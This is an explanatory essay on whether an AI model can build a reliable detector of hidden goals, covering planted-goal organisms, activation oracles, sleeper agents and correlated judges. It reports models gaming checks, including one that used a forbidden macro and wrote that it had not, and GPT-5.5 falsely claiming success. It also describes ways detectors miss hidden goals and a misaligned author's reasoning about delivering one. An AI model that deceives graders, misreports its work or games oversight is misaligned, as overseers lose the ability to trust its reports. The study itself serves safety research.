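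Minder and colleagues gave these results to an agent built on GPT-5, which had to work out what each of 33 organisms had learned. Twenty of the organisms had learned false facts, and most of the others gave harmful advice or kept a word secret. The agent could also send five prompts to both versions of each model. It identified the broad subject of the training in 91% of the organisms, and in 82% when it could send no prompts. An agent that could send 50 prompts but had no activation differences identified it in 39%. Details were harder to recover, and the agent with activation differences scored at least 4 out of 5 on 30% of the organisms, compared with 1% for the other agent.

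The traces are probably a form of overfitting. If every training text is about baking cakes, a model can predict all of them a little better by representing cakes from the first word of any text. To test this explanation, Minder and colleagues reset the part of the activations that lies along *d* to its value before training. The models became worse at predicting the training texts, as expected. Two of the three also became better at predicting ordinary web text, where a constant representation of cakes doesn't help. The result for the third was unclear because training had changed its activations so much overall.

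Ordinary training covers too many subjects for this shortcut to work. Minder and colleagues found few or no such traces after broad chat training, and fainter traces after training on a wider range of subjects. A detector that relies on these traces could therefore find most planted goals but miss one that a model acquired over months of varied training.

Mixing unrelated texts into the training data seemed to be a simple remedy for the traces. One unrelated text for every ten about the false facts weakened them considerably, and with equal amounts no agent's average score was above 2 out of 5. But one of the three models also learned the false facts less well, so there was less for the agent to find.

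### The same behaviour, trained in different ways

A goal that seldom affects behaviour is harder to detect, regardless of how the model acquired it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, therefore compared training methods while keeping the strength of the behaviour roughly constant. They taught small models of about a billion parameters one of three harmless behaviours: stating false facts about baking, preferring Italian food whenever food came up, or mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military. They then adjusted the amount of training until models taught the same behaviour by different methods showed it about equally often. On new prompts, nearly all the models showed their behaviour at a rate within six percentage points of a reference model's.

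Szablewski and colleagues used seven methods to plant behaviours. Six start from a finished model and train it on conversations, on documents or with DPO, each with or without unrelated data mixed in. For the seventh, integrated DPO, they changed some examples in the model's original preference data and repeated its preference training. They could do this because the developers of OLMo 2, one of the base models, had published all of its training data. A model made this way never goes through a separate round of training on its planted behaviour, so it should be a closer match for a model that picked up the behaviour in ordinary training.

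The revised study covers 61 models made in these ways, plus 96 "students". Each student starts as an untouched model of a different type and trains on conversations in which another model, usually one of the organisms, shows the behaviour. The study measured how easy each behaviour was to read by having an investigator model that did not know the behaviour try to name it using an activation oracle. The oracle saw only activations from conversations in which the behaviour should not appear.

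| How the model acquired the behaviour | Average success with an activation oracle |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all seven methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, integrated DPO only | 10.8% |
| Learning from any trained organism | 16.3% |
| Learning from an organism trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Learning from an organism trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Learning from an organism trained with separate DPO | 6.0% |
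| Learning from an organism trained with integrated DPO | 4.8% |

This tool would seem nearly useless if tested only on students of organisms trained with DPO, but moderately good if tested only on directly trained models, even though both groups show the same behaviours about as often. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that students are harder to read because they never encounter the unnatural texts that the organisms trained on. Students learn from a model's answers, which are in its usual style. Training them is also an easier way to produce test models for detectors than integrated DPO, which requires the original training data and much more computing power.

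Other results were hard to predict. The training method that made a behaviour easiest to read often differed by behaviour, tool or base model. Mixing in unrelated data was an unreliable remedy. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it made the behaviour substantially harder to read in two, easier in two and about as easy as before in four. Newly generated training examples made the submarine behaviour harder to read than the original examples had, even though the models mentioned submarines just as often.

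Luck in individual training runs does not seem to explain these differences. When Szablewski and colleagues shuffled the order of the training examples and trained again, the results barely changed, but they checked only the baking behaviour, which was hard to read anyway. AuditBench had also found large differences between training configurations, but without matching the strength of the behaviour across its versions. Szablewski and colleagues' results make those differences easier to believe.

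These results come from very small models with harmless behaviours, and a large model with a dangerous goal might be easier or harder to interpret. Even integrated DPO changes only one late stage of training. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours from earlier stages to be even harder to detect, but they have not tested this.

### When there is no earlier version to compare

The strongest results in both studies came from comparing an organism with the same model before its extra training. Anyone who plants a goal has that earlier model. In the holiday example, researchers can subtract the original assistant's activations from the altered assistant's, and most of the difference will come from the training about Larkspur.

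The assistant that learned from travellers' ratings to describe every hotel pleasingly did so over months, while also learning to read timetables and handle cancellations. The company may have saved copies along the way, but it is unclear which one to compare with the current assistant. An early copy probably lacks the goal, but it also lacks most of the assistant's skills, so the difference would include those skills too. A recent copy may already have the goal, in which case subtracting that copy would remove the evidence of it. An outside auditor might have no earlier copy at all.

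Minder and colleagues tested part of this by comparing ten false-fact organisms with versions of the models from before any chat training, so each difference included the effects of chat training as well as those of the planted facts. The agent identified the facts about as well as before, because the effects of the narrow training stood out so clearly from those of chat training. But a goal learned during the chat training itself might not stand out at all.

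Szablewski and colleagues found that detection was generally worse without a comparison model, and that the pattern of results also changed. For the preference for Italian food, the performance of activation oracles varied widely across the different versions when they had a comparison model, but was about the same on all of them when they didn't. A developer who tests a detector with an earlier version of the model therefore learns little about how it would perform without one. Before using a detector on a production model that has no suitable earlier version, the developer should rerun the planted-goal test with the original models withheld.

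### Deciding what counts as deception

Some detectors look for signs that a model is deceiving people, whatever its goal. To test one, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue that researchers do not yet have enough such examples. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a model systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. Labeling an example as strategic deception therefore means making a claim about what the model believes and wants, which may not be clear from its words alone.

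It can be hard to tell a strategy from a reflex. A dog that whines at the door and then runs out to play has misled its owner about needing the toilet. It may have planned this, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. One way to investigate is to see whether the dog changes its approach when the owner is obviously sceptical. Similarly, when the Larkspur assistant denies having a preference, it may be trying to keep travellers from discovering that preference, or it may have learned to produce a certain sentence when someone asks about preferences.

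Role-play can also be mistaken for lying. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model is a secret service agent guarding documents after a security breach, and the President asks whether they are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, and described itself snapping to attention and looking the President in the eye. Gemini may have been writing fiction, much as a novelist can write a liar's dialogue without lying to the reader. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would probably write such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers, but it seldom named them for prompts from real products.

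A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then had great difficulty getting it to admit it was Gemini. They think the model may have believed the prompt, in which case its claim to be Qwen was false but honest. After the MASK prompts, by contrast, telling Gemini to stop role-playing nearly always brought back its usual identity.

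Model organisms have these problems too, although Smith and colleagues initially hoped that choosing what to teach a model would avoid them. Fine-tuning shapes what a model does, and it can produce the right behaviour by creating just a reflex. Invented documents may give a model a new belief, but they don't always succeed, and researchers have to check for the belief with the same kinds of questions they would ask any other model. If they then train the model to keep the belief secret, its answers to those questions are no longer useful.

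Smith and colleagues see some promise in beliefs that affect a model's behavior beyond what it says. Anthropic's reward-seeking model is an example, because it also acted on biases that its training had never rewarded. But this does not show whether the model denied having a hidden goal as part of a plan or out of trained habit.

The objection matters less for detectors that are supposed to name a specific behaviour than for those that only report deception. Researchers can confirm that an assistant favours Larkspur by counting its recommendations, then check whether the detector named that behaviour. They need to settle the disputed question of whether the model means to deceive anyone only when the detector reports nothing more specific than deception.

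One possible solution is to use the model's written reasoning, since a model that writes that it intends to mislead the user leaves little doubt about its intent. But a detector that does well on such examples may only be responding to the written intention, and could miss a model that doesn't write it down. Studying deception in real use is also difficult, because a model's behavior there has even more possible explanations.

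Smith and colleagues accept that a detector developed on simple cases might work on strategic deception, but they argue that nobody can test this yet. A developer would want such a test before delaying a release because of a detector's warning, especially if the model's behaviour looked normal.

### A probe that did almost too well

A 2024 experiment on Anthropic's "sleeper agents" illustrates the problem. Anthropic had trained these models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Anthropic then looked for a linear probe that could predict, from the prompt alone, whether a model would insert a flaw.

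The researchers built one probe from only two short texts. In both, a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers subtracted the activations at the end of the "yes" text from those at the end of the "no" text, and used the resulting direction as the probe's weights. The texts contained no code, dates or examples of the bad behaviour, but the probe reached an AUROC of 0.993. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models, triggers and harmful behaviours.

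The result looked less impressive after Anthropic investigated why such a simple method worked. Probes built from questions unrelated to danger, but with a clear true answer, reached AUROCs of up to 0.987. Most random directions made poor probes, but the best of 1,000 reached an AUROC of 0.953. Picking out that direction would have required labelled examples, but its existence suggests that the information was easy to find. In the middle layers, activations for coding prompts differed most by whether the model was about to insert a flaw.

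The same method found nothing in Claude 2 before the sleeper-agent training, so the training had created the signal. Anthropic suspected that the signal might be so strong because of how it had inserted the behaviour, and acknowledged that the work was little evidence about deceptive models that might arise naturally. Smith and colleagues use the sleeper agents as an example of behaviour that may be a reflex. If so, an AUROC of 0.993 measures how well the probe detects a trained response to a date, and a model that decides for itself when to misbehave might have no comparable switch.

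### Describing activations in plain words

A newer tool gives more reason for optimism because it does not need an earlier version of the model or a list of things to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the target model together. One copy, the verbaliser *V*, receives an activation *h* and writes a short description of it. The other, the reconstructor *R*, receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the average error:

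error = ‖*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))‖²

To make this error small, the verbaliser has to put information about the activation into words, but the formula doesn't require those words to be readable or true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train the verbaliser to summarise text, which helps keep its descriptions readable. Their autoencoders recover 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried the tool on Anthropic's reward-seeking model from the 2025 auditing game. Investigators had previously relied heavily on the training data to find the planted goal. With the tool, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 could find it without that data. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to show an odd habit, such as putting chocolate in a recipe, and then read descriptions of the model's activations. Some of these attributed the habit to known biases in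 reward models. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same general texts did not reliably help.

This improves on methods that need the training data, but the goal was still planted. The verbaliser starts as a copy of the organism, so it contains whatever the organism learned from the invented documents, and some of its descriptions named the fictional Oxford study. No such study would exist for a goal that came from ordinary training. The researchers also knew from earlier work which layer to examine. When they used a later layer, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but not reward models. When agents could search just the part of the training data that contained the invented documents, the autoencoder gave them no further advantage.

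The tool's use on real models is more relevant to goals that nobody planted. During its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic investigated why early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian long before the answer began, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They suspected faulty training examples and eventually found some with prompts translated into English but answers left untranslated.

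Nobody had planted this behaviour, and the training data confirmed the explanation that the autoencoder helped to produce. Few other cases meet both conditions. But the behaviour was a fault rather than a hidden objective, and anyone who received a Russian answer to an English question would have noticed it. An auditor looking for a hidden objective may have no visible problem to start from.

An example from Claude Mythos Preview is closer to concealment. During training, the model had to complete a task without using macros, which are stored sets of commands. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. The tool's descriptions of the model's activations mentioned a grader that this line might mislead, although the model had written nothing about one. If the descriptions were accurate, the tool revealed a motive that nobody had planted and the model had not disclosed.

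Such descriptions often contain false details, so it is hard to know how far to trust them. For a text about Korean historical records, one description included a particular source that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were correct more often than statements about details, and that statements were more often correct when they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They checked this by comparing the descriptions with the text, but nobody can check a description of a model's motives that way.

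Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced this difficulty when they studied whether Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested, because they could not observe the model's belief. In one test, the model declined an opportunity to blackmail an engineer. It wrote nothing about a test, but a description of its activations called the situation "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The researchers then changed things that ought to affect the belief. Descriptions of this kind generally became less common when they made the prompts more realistic, and more common when they shifted the activations towards those of a model that had been told it was under test. This is decent evidence that the descriptions track the belief, though it does not establish how often the belief is present but missing from the descriptions.

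### Tools for planted goals on ordinary behaviour

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested three of these tools on thousands of behaviours that nobody had planted (*Would This Change Your Answer?*, August 2026). They ran models on prompts taken mostly from real conversations and had Claude Opus 4.6 pick out unexpected behaviour. An agent then edited the prompts to find what caused it.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 had to explain code containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 answers, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. The input names caused the mistake, which appeared in only one of 30 answers after the agent renamed them "a" and "b".

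Experiments like this make it possible to check predictions about behaviour that arose in ordinary training. Karvonen and colleagues showed another model, the predictor, the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour substantially. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was 15 points or less. In some runs the predictor could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. The table gives the predictor's AUROC on 1,294 questions about Gemma.

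| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini's score much worse. The tools also did not help with a second target model or when the predictor could use them more often. Karvonen and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the instructions and settings for each tool, without success.

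The predictors did use the tools' output. In one conversation, Gemma looked up a streaming channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned, having copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated function. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that the name came from Gemma's knowledge of famous streamers and that changing the default would make no difference. The predictor had leaned towards the correct answer before it saw the descriptions.

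According to Karvonen and colleagues, the tools do better in auditing games because a planted goal often shows up in the activations as a concept that does not belong in the conversation. If "Larkspur" is active before anyone has mentioned a hotel chain, an investigator has an obvious clue. In ordinary behaviour, the cause is usually something already in the prompt, such as the name of a function's input. The tools generally detect both the cause and the behaviour but hardly ever connect them. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions stated the connection for only three of the 479 edits that changed the behaviour.

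Even in its successes in the Opus 4.6 audit, the autoencoder may have helped less than it appears. Karvonen and colleagues described four behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had explained with it, including the switch to Russian, and asked two older Claude models to guess the causes. For every behaviour, each model included the correct cause in its first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. Karvonen and colleagues already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier, but an auditor could clearly have formed the same suspicions without looking inside the model.

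The study does not measure how well the tools find hidden objectives. The predictor was given the behaviour to consider and the cause to assess, while an auditor may know neither. Every behaviour occurred in at least 30% of answers and had a cause that someone could test by editing the prompt, whereas a hidden objective may rarely affect what a model does and may come from training. Karvonen and colleagues also did not let the predictor alter the prompt or the activations, because that would have meant running the experiment it was meant to predict. They describe searching for a model organism's planted behaviour as a different use of the tools, for which the tools can be valuable.

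The results make it harder to assume that a tool that finds planted goals will be just as useful on a model nobody altered. Some unplanted goals may still produce an out-of-place concept in a model's activations, as the grader seems to have been in Mythos Preview's, but others may not. For example, an assistant that has learned to please travellers would have hotels, views and satisfied guests represented in its activations, but so would an honest one. Researchers could test for this weakness by planting the goal of pleasing travellers instead of a preference for Larkspur, so that a detector could not succeed just by noticing a concept that doesn't belong in a conversation about hotels.

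## How a detector built in good faith can miss its author's goals

Suppose the coding model is honest and has no wish to protect itself, but its training has, without its knowledge, given it a tendency to tell people whatever will please them at the moment. It writes the best detector it can, and the detector finds every planted goal in the held-out organisms. The detector may still miss the coding model's own tendency, for reasons that depend on how the detector works.

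### An oracle that learned not to report a word

Activation oracles are trained models, so their training can give them blind spots. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) found that training an oracle on a model's activations often made the oracle worse at finding that model's secret.

Bersia and Gaintseva trained copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to play a game in which the model has a secret word and must not say it. The word was leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. Some copies gave helpful clues, while others refused attempts to get the word out of them. They trained half of each kind only on the game, and the other half on an equal mixture of the game and ordinary conversations. This produced 20 target models, four for each word.

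Each oracle began as a copy of ordinary Qwen, which had no secret word, and learned to answer questions about activations. The training differed only in the source of those activations, which was ordinary Qwen for one oracle and a secret-word model for each of the others. Bersia and Gaintseva then recorded a target's activations while the target gave a clue, refused to answer or produced a neutral sentence such as "I understand", and asked an oracle for the secret word.

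The table shows results for targets that gave helpful clues and had trained only on the game. A guess such as "tree" for "leaf" counts as close.

| Source of the oracle's training activations | Exact word | Exact word or close guess |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Qwen | 94% | 99% |
| A model with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A model with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

The oracles that failed still encoded the hidden word. When a target gave a clue, a linear probe on an oracle's late activations correctly identified which of the five words the target was hiding in about 93% of cases, whichever model the oracle had trained on. But the word seldom appeared in the oracle's answer. Bersia and Gaintseva converted the same activations into a ranking of possible next tokens. For targets hiding "leaf", that word had a median rank of 3 in the oracle trained on ordinary Qwen and 8,788 in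 the one trained on a "leaf" model. In the other four oracles, its rank was between 15 and 367.

Undoing the oracle's training in six of its middle layers made the missing word 1.5 to 3 times as probable, so the training seems to have caused the problem. The oracle's outputs also showed little uncertainty. For one set of clues about "leaf", its preferred answer had a probability of 0.86 and the correct word only 0.28.

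The effect was smaller on targets that refused to give clues, whose words were harder for every oracle to name. In a test on a model with two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", each oracle gave its own word a lower probability than the oracle trained on ordinary Qwen did. The "leaf" oracle gave "leaf" 0.011, down from 0.060, and the "moon" oracle gave "moon" 0.143, down from 0.320. The "moon" oracle gave "leaf" about the same probability as before (0.069), while the "leaf" oracle gave "moon" 0.239. Bersia and Gaintseva also report that each oracle gave its own word a lower probability than the other word, but by their own figures this is true only of the "leaf" oracle.

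Bersia and Gaintseva did not identify the exact computation that causes the blind spot. A plausible explanation is that the secret word leaves a trace in nearly everything the target does, while the oracle's training questions are almost never about it. Mentioning the word would not help the oracle answer those questions, so it would learn to ignore the word.

### From a secret word to the author's own goal

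To examine the coding model, developers would probably build an oracle by training a copy of it on the original's activations. If the tendency to please people affects almost every conversation, it would be present throughout the oracle's training, which would seldom require the oracle to mention it. Tests with planted goals might not expose this gap. The oracles in the experiment could still name most words other than their own, so a developer who tested the "leaf" oracle only on other words would have thought it fairly good.

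Much of this is extrapolation. The experiment used one small model and five words, and a tendency to please people is much harder to define than the word "leaf". The words also came from narrow training, which leaves unusually strong traces. A goal from ordinary training might leave a fainter trace, which would be harder to read, but there would also be less for the oracle to learn to ignore.

The oracles in the experiment started from ordinary Qwen, so their blind spots came from the activations they trained on. An oracle made from the coding model would also have the coding model's weights, including whatever produces its goal. Bersia and Gaintseva did not test such an oracle, and starting from those weights might even help it detect the goal. The natural language autoencoder that helped expose Anthropic's reward-seeking model began as a copy of its target.

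The best oracle in the experiment had trained on a model without a secret. Developers could do the same with a version of the coding model from before it acquired its goal, but they may not know which version that is. More varied training may also help. When the two-secret model gave clues, a "leaf" oracle assigned "leaf" 0.043 if its source model had also trained on ordinary conversations, compared with 0.011 if it had not.

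Oracles can also give false reassurance without a blind spot for a particular subject. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) found that oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" to yes-or-no questions regardless of the subject. On a test for sycophancy, one oracle's answers were right half the time, no better than guessing. Yet its AUROC was 0.83 when calculated from how strongly it leaned towards "Yes" or "No". A developer who asks such an oracle whether the coding model has a hidden goal, and reads only the answer, may get a "No" that means very little.

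Asking repeatedly removes some errors. On a similar secret-word task, 46.6% of the oracle's single answers were correct. When Bauer and colleagues kept only the cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were correct, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. Repetition helps with errors that vary from one answer to the next, but an oracle with a learned blind spot might give the same wrong answer ten times. Asking the oracle how sure it is may not help either. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites evidence that a model's written confidence is almost unrelated to whether its answer is right, and reports the same problem in some oracles.

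### A habit that never gets on the list

A scripted detector needs no oracle, but the coding model that writes it has to decide what to look for. For holiday assistants, the model might write checks for secret commissions, favoured chains, hidden fees and worse offers for some nationalities. It would probably omit a check for its own habit of pleasing people, which it treats as good service. The final test may not reveal this omission, because the people who choose the planted goals tend to draw on the same familiar worries.

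People miss things in this way too. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) reproduced the behaviours that led OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Current alignment tests do not check for most of those behaviours, and the paper concludes that researchers are poor at predicting which behaviours will cause trouble. It calls for automated tests that need less human labour. Automation would help with checks that people thought of but had no time to write, but an AI that regards a behaviour as normal could write thousands of checks without covering it.

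Some detectors, such as natural language autoencoders, start without a list, but someone still has to decide which of their descriptions are worrying. The description "The traveller wants to hear that the room is quiet" could come from a model that is about to mislead someone or from one that is simply paying attention. If the coding model sorts the descriptions, it may class this one as harmless.

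One way around the problem is to compare a model's claims with later results. A script could compare the assistant's description of each hotel with the ratings travellers give after their stay. For the coding model, developers could compare how often it reports that a program works with how often the program works when run. A tendency to please people would show up as too many reports of success, whether or not the model classifies that tendency as a fault. But somebody has to think of making the comparison, and for many goals there may be no later result to use.

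### A judge that shares the mistake

Many detectors use a language model to judge the target's outputs. A judge that relies on its own beliefs cannot flag an error it shares with the target. This limits detectors like EleutherAI's contest entry, whose judge first answers each question itself. The problem is greatest when the same model is the detector's author, the judge and the target.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models make the same mistake. Among 71 models tested on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. Among 349 models tested on a second set, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance.

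After accounting for accuracy and other factors, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than two from different companies, by 6.6 percentage points on the larger set and 2.2 on the smaller one. On the larger set, a shared architecture added another 7.6 points. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

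To see how this affects judging, Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key and graded other models against it. Judges gave weaker models too much credit because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own, and some were especially generous to models from their own company. Judges gave better models too little credit because they marked correct answers wrong on questions they had gotten wrong themselves.

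A natural reply is to use judges from several developers. This helps less than the number of judges suggests, as Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found with nine models from seven families. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. If *r* is the average correlation between the judges' errors, *k* judges provide about as much information as this many independent ones:

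*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When they all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Some of the shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, but the judges also had a clear bias in common. In about half of those 51 items, all nine saw a contradiction where most people saw none.

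*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models on 400 pairs of answers, and the judge had to choose the better answer in each pair.

| Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent number of independent judges | Majority vote correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
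| All six large models | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three models from different developers were the most accurate group and also shared the most errors. Across all six large models, the average correlation was 0.42 between models from different developers and 0.40 within the Gemini family, so using judges from different developers added almost no independence. Among smaller models, judges from the same family shared more errors than judges from different families on one dataset and fewer on another. Two copies of a Qwen judge that differed only in their random training seed were more alike than different models were on average.

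The errors of large and small models overlapped little, with a correlation of only 0.07. But the small models made many more errors, and the eleven judges together did slightly worse than the best three. Developers could still use a weaker model to pick out cases for people to check. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes something similar for fact-checking. If a panel's errors tend to coincide on statements it accepts, those statements are checked against sources.

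These studies measure wrong answers and poor choices, and two models can share many of those without sharing a goal. Models from different developers could well share the goal of pleasing people, however, because several companies train their models on human ratings. A judge from another developer would probably notice if the coding model favoured its own maker's products, but it might miss a tendency to please if it had the same tendency.

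Tests with planted goals hide this problem. Researchers plant the preference for Larkspur in the target and leave the judge unaltered, so the judge has no bias toward rating the preference as normal. When the detector examines the coding model and also uses it as the judge, the target and the judge share every goal. A perfect score on planted goals therefore covers only cases in which the judge did not share the target's planted goal.

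### Wrong assurance without sabotage

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, makes a broader argument of this kind. It considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps assess whether the next is safe. The plan produces an estimate of the probability that the next model is scheming, defined as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The paper argues that this estimate could be convincing but badly wrong even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

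The argument depends on tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Training an agent on human approval teaches it to produce work that people approve of, whether or not it is correct, so the errors that remain are the ones people tend to miss. In most sciences, later results expose such mistakes, but here the later result might be a dangerous model that developers have already released.

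Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. In one of the paper's examples, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the purpose of the test to the model being tested. Agents built on the same model are likely to repeat one another's errors, and reviewers may have to read their work quickly because there is so much of it.

Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect hidden errors, but they do not measure whether AI research has more of them than human research. Some of their evidence concerns errors that people did catch. For example, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of its attempts at impossible coding tasks. This is a reason to distrust a model's account of its own work, but it also shows that a test with a known answer can expose such false claims.

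Building a detector looks like an exception to their argument. The coding model does not have to persuade anyone that its detector is good if somebody else can run it on held-out organisms and count the misses. Chen and colleagues made a similar reply about their own automated researchers. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) is also fairly optimistic about empirical work, because it resembles ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating.

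The reply works for the claim that a detector finds planted goals in new models. To apply the result to the coding model, somebody also has to judge how much the organisms resemble it, and there is no score for that. Bowkis and colleagues give almost exactly this judgment as an example of a task that stays hard even after researchers divide a safety assessment into smaller questions. The earlier calculation included this uncertainty as the 30% chance that the detector can't detect the coding model's kind of goal.

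The score becomes less objective if the coding model also chooses which goals to plant. Bowkis and colleagues warn that when agents both define a measure and optimise against it, a flaw in the measure affects all the work that follows. The coding model would leave the tendency to please people out of both the detector and the test, so the detector could get a perfect score despite missing it. People should choose the goals, preferably using complaints about real assistants as well as their own ideas.

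If the detector reports that the coding model tells users what they want to hear, the developers must also decide whether this is a hidden objective, ordinary politeness or a false alarm. They would look up the answer for a planted goal, but here they might ask the coding model to investigate, and it could honestly say that the behaviour is normal.

Several clean results can be just as hard to interpret. Suppose the coding model writes three detectors and none of them finds a hidden goal in it. With the numbers from the earlier calculation, including the 30% chance of blindness, the probability of a hidden goal falls from 10% to about 1.1% if the detectors' errors are independent. If either all three are blind or none are, because they share an author, the probability falls only to 3.8%, compared with 4.9% after a single detector. Bowkis and colleagues regard such hidden connections between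 pieces of evidence as a major source of false confidence, because each result can be correct while the conclusion is wrong.

They suggest that further research test agents on finished projects whose results the agents have not seen. Developers could similarly ask the coding model to predict how well its detector will do on a new kind of organism before anyone runs it. Accurate predictions would be some evidence that the coding model can judge which results carry over. But it could predict these results well and still be wrong about how well the detector would work on the coding model itself, and its developers would have no result to check that prediction against.

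## What an AI shows by building a tool that could expose it

Even if developers cannot check how well the detector works on the coding model, they may hope to learn something from the fact that the model built it. A model with a hidden objective has a reason not to help people search for hidden objectives, so a coding model that builds a detector that finds nearly every planted goal may have no hidden objective.

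### Why a good detector might be a costly signal

In 1973, the economist Michael Spence explained how an action can reveal something that nobody can observe directly. An employer cannot see how able an applicant is, but if less able people find it harder to get a degree, having one is evidence of ability, even if the course taught nothing useful for the job.

A hotel can send the same kind of signal by promising a refund to any guest who hears noise at night. A hotel on a quiet street can afford this promise, but one beside a motorway would lose money on it, so a traveller can infer that a hotel making the promise is probably quiet. The traveller couldn't infer this if both hotels would make the promise.

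A misaligned author model might lose a great deal if its detector works, because developers who discovered its goal could delay its release or retrain it, while an aligned author loses nothing. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* points out that developers who can detect misalignment can also study ways to prevent or remove it, and can even train models against the detector. A misaligned author that wanted later models to share its goal would therefore have another reason not to build a working detector.

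### How much delivery should change the estimate

Here, an author "delivers" if it hands over a detector that passes the test on held-out organisms. Delivery changes the odds that the author is aligned as follows:

odds after delivery = odds before × P(delivers, if aligned) / P(delivers, if misaligned)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose developers are 90% confident that the coding model is aligned, or odds of 9 to 1. Suppose also that an aligned author delivers 80% of the time, since even honest attempts at a hard task can fail, and a misaligned author delivers 60% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.33, so if the model delivers, the odds rise to 12 to 1 and confidence rises to about 92%.

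The table keeps the aligned author's rate at 80% and varies the other one. All the rates are invented.

| Misaligned author delivers | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after delivery | Confidence after no delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 60% | 1.33 | 92% | 82% |
| 20% | 4 | 97% | 69% |
| 5% | 16 | 99% | 65% |

The argument is persuasive only if misaligned authors rarely deliver a working detector. A more accurate detector strengthens it only if misaligned authors are also less likely to deliver one that good. If misaligned authors deliver 60% of the time, a failure changes the estimate more than a success does, but after a failure developers would have to work out whether the author was unwilling or unable.

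The starting estimate matters too. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* describes developers whose training ideas produce a misaligned AI 90% of the time. If they began with 10% confidence in the coding model, the same delivery would raise their confidence to only about 13%.

Asking ten copies of the coding model for a detector would not help much. If the ten deliveries were independent, confidence would rise from 90% to more than 99%. But the 60% may mean that six in ten misaligned models always deliver and the rest never do, in which case deliveries after the first would add little evidence.

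### Why a misaligned author might deliver anyway

A misaligned author that weighs its options would compare the risk of delivering with the cost of not delivering. Let *q* be the chance, in the author's own estimate, that the detector catches it, *a* the chance that developers act on the result, *L* the author's loss if they do, and *s* its loss if it fails to deliver. Delivering is the better choice when:

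*q* · *a* · *L* < *s*

If *L* is 100, *s* is 10 and *a* is 50%, the author should deliver whenever it thinks the detector has less than a 20% chance of catching it.

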